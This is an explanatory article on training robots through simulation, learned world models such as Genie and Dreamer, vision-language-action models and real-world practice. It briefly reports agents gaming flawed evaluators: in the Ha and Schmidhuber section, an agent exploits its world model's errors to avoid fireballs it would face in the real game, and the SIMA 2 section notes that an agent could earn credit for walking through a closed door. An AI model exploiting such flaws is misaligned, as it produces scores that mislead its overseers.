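The team stopped this spiral by adjusting ordinary settings, without a new algorithm. They kept earlier data in the replay memory and gradually increased the share of new data. Where the old data weren't available, they collected some real experience with the unchanged policy before training. They updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. If each critic update removes 10% of the remaining error, about 12% of the original error (0.9²⁰) is left when the policy changes.

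At first the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it. After roughly ten minutes of real-world training, including resets, it succeeded almost every time. The Go1's improvement is weaker evidence about closing the gap between simulation and reality, because the team had limited its training in simulation to leave room for learning. People still had to reset the robots.

Even with fine-tuning, a policy needs variation in simulation. In experiments by As and colleagues, Go1 policies trained in 128 and in 8,192 randomised copies of the simulator did about equally well in simulation, but the policy trained with fewer copies was less stable on the real robot.

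### Why the gap depends on the robot

*RESET* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on four robots, both in simulation and in reality, which few studies do. Its controllers are programs written by AI coding agents instead of neural policies, but they improve through practice in a simulator, so they face the same kind of gap between simulation and reality. The team built the simulated scenes from one real demonstration per task, let the agents revise their programs in those scenes, and ran the final versions on the robots without changes.

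| Robot | Simulation | Reality | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, two arms on a fixed base | 97% | 91% | 80 |
| Franka, two arms on a fixed base | 96% | 95% | 80 |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms on a lift | 80% | 76% | 80 |
| Unitree G1, humanoid | 84% | 33% | 40 |

The first three robots did eight tasks, such as stacking cups and opening a drawer. The G1's figures cover the four tasks it attempted in both settings. In simulation, its lower body was fixed in place. On the real robot, a separate controller shifted the body to keep it balanced whenever the arms moved. The program didn't correct for this shift, which doesn't happen with an arm bolted to a table.

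The drop from 84% to 33% measures the effect of leaving the balance controller out of the simulation, so it doesn't mean that humanoids always lose this much. No amount of practice in that simulator could have prepared the program for the controller's effect.

Sun and colleagues also recreated the layout of each real trial in simulation. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of trials on the xTrainer and 90% on the LIFT2. The LIFT2 result is more impressive because the xTrainer nearly always succeeds in both settings, so its outcomes would match about 89% of the time even if they were unrelated, compared with about 66% for the LIFT2.

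The type of error matters too. When the team took programs that worked in the correct simulation and made the objects 10% to 20% larger, success fell to 50% or less in 12 of 18 cases. It fell that far in three of six cases when they lowered the table by 2 centimetres, in two of six when they tripled the mass, and in none when they cut friction to less than a third of its original value. Practice with varied masses and friction fixed one of the two mass failures, raising success with a heavy mug from 10% to 100%, but success with the heavy drawer stayed at 0%.

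### Why walking transferred before handling objects

Walking became dependable sooner than turning a block in a robot hand, although OpenAI reported in August 2018 that its hand could turn a real block, about five months before the ANYmal results. Hwangbo and colleagues used their walking policies for more than three months without retraining, while the robot gained about 2 kilograms of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff. The hand's policy lost most of its performance after the hand's hardware was changed.

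Walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. ANYmal's rigid parts and good bearings behave much as textbook physics predicts, so once the team had a model of the motors, few other sources of error remained in the simulation. A basic walking policy can also work without a camera. A robot that handles objects, however, has to find them first, and their shape, weight and friction may all be unknown. Simulators are likewise more accurate for walking than for tasks that involve cameras or a lot of contact, according to As and colleagues.

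Walking also tolerates larger errors than inserting a peg into a hole. If a foot lands a centimetre from the intended spot, the robot can usually correct for it on the next step, but a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance won't go in if it's a centimetre off.

Soft objects are harder still, because simulating how they bend is either slow or inaccurate. Tao and colleagues got around this by modelling a cable as a chain of short rigid pieces, which a graphics processor can simulate quickly. Their real robot arm routed a nylon rope through one clip in 24 of 24 trials and through three in a row in 18 of 24. It did equally well with an Ethernet cable, but routed a thicker HDMI cable through three clips in only 14 of 24 trials.

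## Making simulated worlds look real

A robot that works from camera images needs a simulator that computes the physics and draws a picture at every step. These are separate jobs, so a scene can look realistic but move unrealistically, or the reverse.

Suppose a glass slides off a table 75 centimetres high at 1 metre per second. It should hit the floor about 0.39 seconds later, roughly 39 centimetres out from the edge. A simulator can get both numbers right even if it draws the glass as a plain grey cylinder. A video generator can make the glass photorealistic, meaning that it looks like a camera image, with perfect reflections, yet show it taking a full second to fall or sinking into the tabletop before it reaches the edge. The simulator's result is better evidence of where a real glass would land, even though the video looks more real.

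How a simulated glass looks matters more when a robot has to find it among other dishes, and how it moves matters more when the robot has to catch it. Developers build visual worlds in four main ways: by hand, by scanning buildings, by combining photographs with a physics engine, and by training a neural network on video.

### Hand-built rooms and scanned buildings

DeepMind Lab, which Beattie, Leibo and colleagues released in 2016, is a hand-built world where an agent explores mazes from a first-person view. It runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a shooting game from 1999. The images look like those of an old video game, but the computer can draw them quickly, and the program stores the position of every object.

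NVIDIA's Isaac Sim is a modern equivalent for robots. People model each object's shape and materials and place the lights, and the software can trace light rays to produce realistic shadows and reflections. This takes a lot of labour and computation. In tests by Jia and colleagues, who are promoting a rival, the ray-tracing renderer often ran out of graphics memory when drawing many copies of a scene at high resolution. A hand-built room also tends to lack the scratches and clutter of a real one, because somebody would have to model them.

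Scanning a real building avoids having to model one by hand. Habitat, a simulator that Savva, Kadian and colleagues presented in 2019, loads three-dimensional scans of homes and offices, so the layout and the clutter are real. But most of a scan can't move. A mug may be fused to the table it stood on, and cupboard doors usually don't open. Researchers mainly use Habitat for navigation, where this matters little.

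Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested one such method on a real robot. The method searches a building for a named object by estimating which rooms are likely to contain it. It found the object in 54% of searches in scanned buildings. On Spot, a four-legged robot, it succeeded in 30 of 66 searches (45%) on a university floor. In two of the failures, the operator had to stop Spot as it tried to walk through glass.

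Chance could easily produce an eight-point gap between simulation and reality in 66 trials. The real test was also harder, because it included small objects such as a whiteboard marker, while the simulated one used only medium and large objects. Without the small objects, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 searches, or 52%. The glass is more informative than the percentages because it is a specific danger that the scanned buildings had not prepared the method for.

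### How Gaussian splats become an image

Gaussian splatting, which Kerbl and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage2Matter*, give the formula for the shape of one blob:

G(x) = exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is a point in space, μ is the centre of the blob, and the matrix Σ sets how far the blob stretches in each direction. G is 1 at the centre and fades towards 0 further out. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour, and the colour can change with the viewing angle, which helps imitate highlights.

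To draw an image, the program flattens each blob into an ellipse on the screen and sorts the ellipses by distance. It then mixes their colours at each pixel, from front to back:

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

The colour of blob i is cᵢ, and αᵢ is its opacity multiplied by the fraction left after fading at that pixel. Suppose a red blob with α = 0.6 lies in front of a white one with α = 0.5, with a solid grey wall behind both. The red blob supplies 60% of the pixel's colour, the white blob supplies half of the remaining 40%, and the wall supplies the last 20%.

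To make the blobs, Gao and colleagues film a room with a handheld camera, and existing software works out where the camera was for each frame. A program then draws the blobs as seen from those positions and compares the result with the real frames pixel by pixel. It adjusts every blob to reduce the difference, so nobody has to model the objects or choose their colours by hand.

But a cloud of blobs has no surface, and a physics engine needs surfaces to detect collisions. Gao and colleagues therefore use a generative model to make a closed solid shape for each object, and line it up with the blobs. They also place a board of known size where the robot will stand, because video alone doesn't show how big the scene is. Jia and colleagues attach the blobs to the physics engine's rigid bodies, so the picture of a cup moves when the simulated cup does. Their system, GS-Playground, can build a scene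 from one photograph in under five minutes. It draws about 10,000 images a second across 2,048 copies of a scene, or about five a second per copy.

The blobs' colours include the lighting from the original photographs, so a cup photographed in shadow stays dark after a simulated robot moves it into the light. Jia and colleagues also report trouble with transparent and highly reflective objects, so the glass on the table would be one of the harder things to reproduce. Their system can't yet handle cloth or liquids. Photographs also don't show how heavy or slippery an object is, so the researchers set mass and friction by hand or varied them during training.

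### How a world model predicts the next frame

A world model learns its predictions from recorded experience, so it can do without both the list of objects and the equations of contact. A typical design has three steps. An encoder compresses the current frame into a short list of numbers, z. A second network predicts the next list from the earlier ones and the latest action, a:

zₜ₊₁ ~ p( z | z₁, …, zₜ, aₜ )

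A decoder then turns the new list into an image. The symbol ~ means the program draws one possibility at random, because the same action can have several outcomes. The program adds the new frame to the history, the user or agent acts again, and the cycle repeats.

During training, the network predicts the next frame of a recorded video, and the program adjusts the network's weights to bring the prediction closer to the actual frame. If many recordings show objects falling after they pass an edge, the network will tend to show the glass falling too, but no part of the program calculates the 0.39 seconds.

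Because each frame depends on frames the model generated earlier, small errors can accumulate, as they do in a policy that copies demonstrations. The model also works from a limited history, and once something has dropped out of that history, the model has to make it up again. A physics engine, by contrast, stores each object's position until something moves it.

Such models can also be expensive to run. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) questions whether they will have valuable applications soon, given their cost.

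### World models for training an agent: 2018 to Dreamer

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in *World Models* (2018) that an agent could practise entirely inside a network's predictions and then play the real game. In one task, based on the game Doom, the agent moves from side to side to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives. Their world model learned from 10,000 games of random play.

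The agent soon found the model's mistakes. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions nearly free of randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. It had learned to move in ways that stopped the model from producing fireballs. With more randomness, this trick became unreliable, and the agent's average fell to 918 steps inside the model but rose to 1,092 in the real game. A high score in a learned world can therefore mean that the agent has found a fault in that world.

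In Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues first published in 2019, the agent collects experience from the real task, updates its world model, practises on short sequences the model predicts, and returns to the real task with the improved policy, then repeats the cycle. If the policy has come to depend on an error in the model, the new experience reveals this and training can correct it. The agent practises directly on the compressed lists of numbers, so the program doesn't have to draw images during practice.

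The second version, in 2020, reached human level on the usual Atari benchmark by median score. The third, in 2023, used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. In 2022, the same approach taught a real four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator. None of this required predictions that would look convincing to a person, because a world model for control only has to be accurate about what affects the reward.

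### Genie 1 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models are instead meant to generate worlds that people and agents can explore. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie team thinks companies use the term "world model" for such different things that the systems can hardly be compared directly.

The first Genie, from February 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not show which buttons the players had pressed, so the model had to infer the actions. *Genie*, a commentary on that work, explains that the network had to reconstruct each frame from the earlier frames and a very small code. The earlier frames already showed the scenery, so it was most useful for the code to record what had changed, such as a step left or a jump. A user could then play by choosing a code.

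Genie 2, which generated three-dimensional scenes from a single image, followed in December 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) presented it as a way to relieve a shortage of varied worlds for training agents. *Game Worlds on Tap* reports that it combined an encoder, a decoder and a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It also had a better memory than some of its predecessors and could redraw at least some of what had gone out of view. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had tried an earlier playable model that created a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down.

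In August 2025, Genie 3 generated scenes from text at 24 frames a second. Its images were 720 pixels high, up from 360 in Genie 2, and had about four times as many pixels. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 3 could run for several minutes before visible errors appeared, whereas Genie 2 had a theoretical limit of one minute and often failed much sooner.

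*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on October 27, 2026. It adds sound, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated request into steps and checks the generated frames to keep those steps on track (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

| Version | Date | Kind of world | Image height | Reported duration |
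|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | February 2024 | Two-dimensional games | 90 pixels | Memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 3D, from an image | 360 pixels | Up to 1 minute, often less |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 3D, from text | 720 pixels | Several minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | 3D with sound | Not given on the model's page | 1 or 2 minutes |

The reported durations don't all measure the same thing, so they aren't good evidence of progress or decline. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's official page, lists around a minute of continuous interaction. The claim of doubling may be based on the public version of Genie 3, which stopped each session after 60 seconds although the underlying model could run for longer. A fair comparison would involve running both models on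 the same scenes and recording when the first object changed.

Genie 4's official page lists several faults. Objects and details can drift, especially in long sessions, after several changes by text, or when the user moves around. Interactions between several characters are still difficult, the model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and written text is often illegible unless the user specified it at the start. According to the page, Google also shortened the demonstration clips.

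Viewers found drift even in those clips, and *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collected their observations. A castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist who starts bareheaded later has a helmet, although the published prompt asks for a driver without one. These observations are too casual to show how often such errors happen.

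Google DeepMind describes an early experiment in which its Gemini 4 Argon model writes a step-by-step plan for a robot and sends each step to Genie 4 as a text caption. Genie 4 then generates a video of the robot carrying out the plan. Google DeepMind calls this an "infinite playground for robotics simulations", but a real robot's policy sends commands to motors, and a caption such as "pick up the red piece" doesn't include those commands or anything that could go wrong with them. The video can therefore show what success would look like without testing whether the robot would succeed. In another Google DeepMind example, a robot arm squeezes liquid from a pipette and sets off tiny electric sparks because the prompt asked for sparks.

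### SIMA 2, an agent that practises in generated worlds

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, is an agent built on a Gemini model. It receives the screen image and an instruction in words, and plays 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It trained mostly in ordinary video games, starting with recordings of people playing.

The agent can then improve through its own practice. One Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, another model scores the attempts, and the next version of the agent trains on the scored attempts. DeepMind ran this process in games and in worlds generated by Genie 3. PC Gamer's *You've got basically one AI playing in the mind of another AI* takes its title from how Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, described putting the agent in a Genie 3 world.

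The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* points out that Genie 3 has no information about the agent's goal and responds only to its actions. This is a useful safeguard, because the model can't draw the outcome the agent wants. Scoring is less reliable than in Atari games, where the emulator stores the true score. A generated world stores no record of whether a door is open, so a model has to judge that from the picture. An agent that walks through a closed door may therefore receive credit if the picture looks fine afterwards. Because SIMA 2 controls a keyboard and mouse, its results are evidence more about following instructions and finding a route than about moving a robot's joints.

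### Does realism help robots?

Jia and colleagues report the most dramatic result in favour of realism. They trained a policy in GS-Playground to grasp a block from camera images, then trained the same kind of policy with the same settings in three other simulators, including Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground. On a real robot arm, the GS-Playground policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, while the other three policies each failed all 20.

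The gap of 18 against 0 is too large to be chance, but general realism may not explain it. GS-Playground's images reconstructed the actual test scene, so its policy had practised against the right background. Other projects have succeeded with images that don't look real. Marangola and colleagues trained their cube-lifting arm on plain images with a ready-made vision network, and OpenAI's cube tracker relied on domain randomisation. The three losing simulators might have done much better with one of these methods.

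Gao and colleagues made a more demanding comparison between simulated and real data. They trained one version of a vision-language-action model on 300 simulated demonstrations per task and another on 50 real ones, then tested each version 30 times per task on the same robot.

| Task | Successes after real data | Successes after simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a banana | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
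| Grasp a croissant | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Press a button | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Push or pull objects | 25 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

In total, the robot succeeded in 110 of 120 trials after training on real data and 100 of 120 after training on simulated data. Simulated training did slightly worse on all four tasks and needed six times as many demonstrations, although the paper's summary says it can match real training. With 50 simulated demonstrations, grasping succeeded only 14 times with the banana and 18 with the croissant. Simulated data may still be worthwhile, because a computer can produce about one demonstration a minute, as fast as a person can, and can run continuously.

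Gao and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from the objects' appearance. When they drew the banana and croissant as ordinary computer models instead of splats, successful grasps fell from 50 in 60 trials to 47, a difference too small to mean much. The robot worked in the same space they had filmed, so the experiment shows that copying a workspace helps in that workspace, but not that the policy would work in another kitchen.

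In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022), Joanne Truong and colleagues argued that a less realistic simulation can train robots better. They trained four-legged robots to navigate by camera in two kinds of simulation. One computed the movements and contacts of the legs, while the other moved the whole body at the commanded speed. The simpler simulation led to better navigation on a real robot. It ran faster, so the policy got more practice, and it left out the detailed leg physics, whose errors the policy could have learned to depend on.

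This result concerns a simulation's physics rather than its visuals, although Chua and colleagues cite it as a counter-intuitive finding about simulation in general. The shortcut also suits a robot like Spot, which comes with a good walking controller, so the navigation policy doesn't have to control the legs. It would be useless for training the walking controller itself.

Simulations of tasks that depend on touch need to model contact as well as appearance. In *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026), a robot puts a 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole. If the block catches on the edge, it twists out of position and the attempt fails, however realistic the images are. *ConCent* therefore starts with rough shapes taken from splats of the objects, records one real demonstration, and adjusts the shapes until the simulated block moves as the real one did. It also uses splats to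 render the objects realistically for the robot's camera-based policy.

Realistic images may be more useful for testing policies than for training them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo, a video-generating model, to generate the next frames from a robot's actions and keep the views from several cameras consistent. A policy chose actions based on the generated images, and Veo generated what followed. The team could also edit the first image to add an unfamiliar object or change the background.

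The team then checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, using eight versions of the Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks. The simulated tests, which used actions instead of captions, correctly predicted the policies' relative performance and which kinds of change would reduce it most. This is much stronger evidence than attractive clips. But all eight policies belonged to one family. A video model that ranks them correctly could still be wrong about a different kind of policy, particularly one that exploits the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

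### Checks to run on a simulated world

A simple check is to restart the same scene 20 times and push the glass past the edge in the same way each time. A world model draws its outcomes at random, so where the glass lands can vary somewhat, but it should always fall. The next step is to change one thing. A harder push should send the glass further out, and a heavier glass should be harder to move. Popular AI recommends repeating collisions under changed conditions and counting the failures, including those a launch video would never show.

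One way to test a simulated world's memory is to put a glass behind a box, turn the camera away for 5, 30 and 60 seconds, and see whether the glass is still there. Moving a chair first makes the test better, because a model that has kept only the opening image can redraw the original room perfectly but will put the chair back where it started. A simulator with a physics engine should pass easily because it stores every object's position.

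A fall can be checked without knowing the size of anything on the screen, because an object that drops from rest covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 in successive equal periods. In a video with 24 frames a second, the glass should fall 7.7 centimetres in the first three frames, 23 in the next three and 38 in the three after that. If the camera is still and films from the side, these distances can be measured in pixels instead. Slow motion keeps the ratio but makes the fall take too long, so timing the whole fall is a separate check. If the table is 75 centimetres high, the glass should land after a little more than nine frames.

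A world can fail these checks and still be useful for choosing between policies, so anyone who wants it for that purpose should compare its rankings with reality. Run several policies in both, rank them by success rate, and compute the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the top two of four policies swap places, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Four policies are too few to prove much, because a simulator that ranked them at random would still get the order exactly right one time in 24.

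A simulator can also rank methods correctly but greatly understate the gap between them. In the peg-insertion test by Marangola and colleagues, the better of the two training methods led by 4 percentage points in simulation and by 43 on the real arm.

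## Training robots on human demonstrations and real-world practice

Practice on a real robot avoids a simulator's errors, but it is slow and wears down the hardware. Google's researchers first tried it with the method used for Atari games, trial and error guided by a score. Most of the field later turned to training robots to copy people, and some developers have since added trial and error back as a second stage.

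### Learning to grasp by trial and error

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms reach into bins of household objects more than 800,000 times over about two months. A network learned to use a camera image and a proposed gripper movement to predict the probability that a grasp would succeed. The program scored many candidate movements, chose the best, and repeated this as the gripper approached an object. Nobody had to label the attempts, because the gripper's opening showed whether it held something, and camera images taken before and after it dropped the object provided a second check.

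In 100 test grasps with unfamiliar objects, the arm failed 20% of the time. A method that chose a grasp from one image and then moved the arm without using any new images failed 43% of the time.

That network predicted only whether a grasp would work. QT-Opt, Google's 2018 system, used Q-learning as DQN did, so it could also give a high value to a movement that prepares for a grasp, such as pushing two blocks apart. Because a gripper's movements are continuous, QT-Opt could not score every possible one, so it searched for an action close to the best. It scored 64 random actions, kept the best six, drew 64 more near those and chose the one with the highest score. The reward was 1 if the arm held an object at the end and 0 if not, with a small penalty for each step.

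Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over about four months. Training on those recordings alone gave a success rate of 87% on objects the arms had never handled. After another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy, the success rate rose to 96% over roughly 700 test grasps, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. The additional attempts made up less than 5% of the data, so practice with the latest policy improved the success rate more per attempt than the earlier recordings did.

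Grasping suits this kind of training unusually well. Levine's robot arms succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts while still moving at random, which gave them plenty of reward to learn from. Success is easy to detect, and dropping the object back into the bin resets the scene. Folding a shirt is harder to learn this way because random movement will almost never fold one, a program can't easily distinguish a good fold from a bad one, and someone has to crumple the shirt again afterwards.

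Google's attempt to extend the method, *MT-Opt* (2021) by Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues, used 9,600 hours of robot time for 12 tasks, such as placing food on a plate and covering an object with a cloth. That is an average of 800 hours per task, even though the tasks shared data and were all fairly simple rearrangements of objects on a table.

### Copying a human operator

A person who knows how to fold a shirt can steer a robot through the task. In ALOHA, a two-armed system that Tony Zhao and colleagues built in 2023 for under $20,000, the operator moves two small arms by hand and two larger ones copy their movements. A computer records the camera images and joint angles 50 times a second.

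The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to give the operator's action a high probability. Training minimises

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is a recorded observation, aᵢ is the action the operator took next, N is the number of recorded steps and θ is the network's weights. A step adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives the operator's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The calculation needs no failed attempts, so it takes far fewer resources than QT-Opt's practice.

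But the loss covers only situations the operator visited. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and a task takes 200 steps. If the robot recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.2 bad steps per attempt. If the first mistake takes it outside the situations in the recordings and it never recovers, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, and the average attempt contains about 19 bad steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length.

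One remedy is to let the robot make mistakes and have a person supply the right action for each situation that results. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon turned this into an algorithm, DAgger, in 2011. With DAgger, the robot's total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square, but a person has to keep supplying corrections while the robot practises.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of decisions instead. Their policy predicts a chunk of up to 100 movements at once, enough for up to two seconds. In their comparison, average success rose from 1% with single movements to 44% with chunks of 100. After training on about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the real arms slotted a battery into a remote control and opened a small condiment cup in 80% to 90% of attempts. Each policy handled only one task in one laboratory setup.

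### How a vision-language-action model produces a movement

A policy trained on 50 recordings of one battery has no information about what a mug is. A vision-language-action model (VLA) gets some from photographs and text on the web. The San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published an influential design, π0, in October 2024. With the instruction "put the mug in the sink", it works roughly like this:

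1. The developers start with a network of about 3 billion weights that other researchers have already trained to answer questions about images. They add a smaller network of 300 million weights to produce movements.
2. They train both on robot demonstrations, each paired with an instruction in words.
3. On the robot, the model receives the instruction, the current images from two or three cameras and the angles of the joints.
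4. It outputs the next 50 sets of joint commands, which last one second on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.
5. The robot carries out the first half-second of commands, takes new images and runs the model again.

The model doesn't need a separate program to find the mug and plan a path to it, but it receives new images only when it runs. *CLIFT* (2026) presents a method for specialising one of Google's VLAs through repeated rounds of training. Its humanoid carries out each 1.6-second chunk in full before the model runs again. If someone moves the mug just after a chunk starts, the arm may keep reaching for the old spot for more than a second.

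VLAs differ in how they represent movement. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, wrote actions as text. It divided the range of each movement into 256 bins and used the bin numbers as words. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each bin covers about 0.4 millimetres, and a movement of 1.2 centimetres to the right becomes the number 158. Developers can then train an ordinary language network as usual, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

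A language network, however, produces its tokens one at a time. For a robot that needs 14 joint commands at each of 50 time steps per second, a one-second chunk contains 50 × 14 = 700 numbers. The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three actions a second, even without chunks.

π0 uses flow matching, which produces the whole chunk together by gradually turning random noise into a movement. In training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk A and some noise ε, and mixes them:

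x = (1 − τ)ε + τA

where τ lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network v then learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, by minimising

L = E ‖ v(x, τ, o) − (A − ε) ‖²

where o is the observation, including the instruction. On the robot, the program starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, adding 0.1 × v each time. For a single joint whose demonstrated command is 0.8 and whose noise is −0.4, the direction is 1.2, so each step adds 0.12 and the tenth arrives at 0.8.

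In practice the recordings contain many suitable movements for the same task. Suppose half the operators reached around a box on the left and half on the right. A policy that minimised the plain squared error would average the two paths and hit the box. With flow matching, the random starting point leads to one side or the other. Text tokens also avoid the collision, because the network picks one bin instead of averaging them.

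The choice between the two is therefore mostly about speed. *FAST* (2025), by Karl Pertsch and colleagues, compressed chunks into far fewer tokens, much as a JPEG file compresses a picture. The version of π0 that used these tokens trained up to five times faster than the flow-matching version, but took about 750 milliseconds to produce a one-second chunk, compared with about 100 for flow matching. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, used tokens for most of its training and flow matching on the robot.

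### More robots, then more homes

The first models in this line were trained on a lot of data from very few places. For RT-1, published in December 2022, Google's operators recorded demonstrations over 17 months, mostly in office kitchens.

| Model | Date | Robot data | Test on something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | December 2022 | 130,000 demonstrations from 13 robots | 76% on new instructions, against 97% on trained ones |
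| RT-2 | July 2023 | RT-1's demonstrations, plus web images and text | 62% with unfamiliar objects and settings, against 32% for RT-1 |
| RT-2-X | October 2023 | Part of Open X-Embodiment: over a million recordings from 22 types of robot | About three times RT-2's success at skills recorded on other robots |
| π0 | October 2024 | About 10,000 hours from 7 robot setups, plus public data | Learned new tasks after further training |
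| π0.5 | April 2025 | About 400 hours from mobile robots in some 100 homes, plus other robots and web data | Tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training |

RT-2 is the clearest evidence for the value of web data, because it was trained on the same robot demonstrations as RT-1. It could move a can to a picture of a named celebrity, although no operator had demonstrated that. Its developers found that web data did not teach it new movements, but only let it combine the skills in the robot recordings in new ways.

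Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from 21 institutions to test whether data from one robot helps train another. For laboratories with little data of their own, RT-1 trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, in relative terms, than each laboratory's own method. For laboratories with large data sets, the pooled data improved the much larger RT-2 network but not the small RT-1 network.

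π0 showed how far dexterity could go with enough demonstrations. It took laundry from a dryer, carried it to a table and folded it, though its developers first trained it further on each such task, with between 5 and more than 100 hours of extra recordings. With π0.5, the company measured how many different homes the training needed. Performance in unfamiliar homes rose with the number of training locations and, at about 100, came close to that of a model trained on data from the test home itself. That is encouraging, but the company scored the share of steps completed, so a robot that put away most of the dishes earned most of the credit.

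*HuGe* (2026), a study of VLAs for humanoids, reports that by late 2026 models of this kind could make coffee, set a table and insert connectors, although most of the progress had come on arms with a fixed base. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) points out that most of the training data still came from robots, which people have to operate. *HuGe* instead trains mainly on first-person videos of people doing tasks with their hands, then uses a smaller amount of robot data to adapt the model to the robot's body.

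### Practice after imitation

A policy trained to copy human demonstrations is rarely faster or more reliable than the people it copied. It also repeats its own mistakes, because the training loss doesn't depend on whether it completes the task, such as folding a towel. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence added practice to the training of a model called π\*0.6.

Trial and error is much easier from this starting point than it was for QT-Opt, because a policy that already succeeds in half of its attempts to fold the towel has plenty of successes to learn from. In each round, the robot attempts the task, a person sometimes takes over to correct it, and someone marks every attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

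The program uses these estimates to judge which movements helped. If the estimate drops from 300 remaining steps to 220 over 50 steps, the robot has got 80 steps closer in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the robot fumbles and the estimate is still 300 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50. The program labels the better movements "positive" and the others "negative", and counts every human correction as positive. The policy trains on all the movements, with the labels as part of its input. Afterwards, the robot always runs with the label set to "positive".

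This avoids a difficulty with PPO, whose objective needs the probability of each action under the old and new policies. A flow-matching network can't easily compute those probabilities, but it can take an extra word as input.

Physical Intelligence reported that, on its hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. These results are stronger evidence that practice improves performance on a chosen task than that it builds general ability, because the company ran the practice rounds separately for each task, with people on hand to correct the robots and judge their attempts.

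*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a survey of published results by an employee of the software company eesel, lists π0.7, from April 16, 2026, as Physical Intelligence's newest model. Utomo found that the company charts the model's success rates relative to specialist policies trained with reinforcement learning. A generalist that matches such a specialist would be a real advance, but a buyer can't tell from a relative figure how often the robot fails.

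### Gemini Robotics 2 and whole-body control

Google DeepMind, which released its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, has published plainer numbers. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) paired a VLA with a planning model that breaks a request into steps and instructs the VLA on each. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the page for that VLA, lists an average progress score of 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, but only 0.54 when the task called for different movements. Like RT-2, the VLA was better at recognising new things than at moving in new ways.

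Those models moved only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced on July 30 that the new VLA could control a whole humanoid, including its legs. In the main demonstration, Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, is told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

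*ALV* (2026), another humanoid project, gives two reasons why whole-body control is hard. An operator can steer two robot arms with two smaller arms, but recording a whole body that walks, bends and grasps is much harder, so demonstrations are scarce. The movements also have to be better, because a clumsy movement may make a humanoid fall, whereas an arm on a table can continue.

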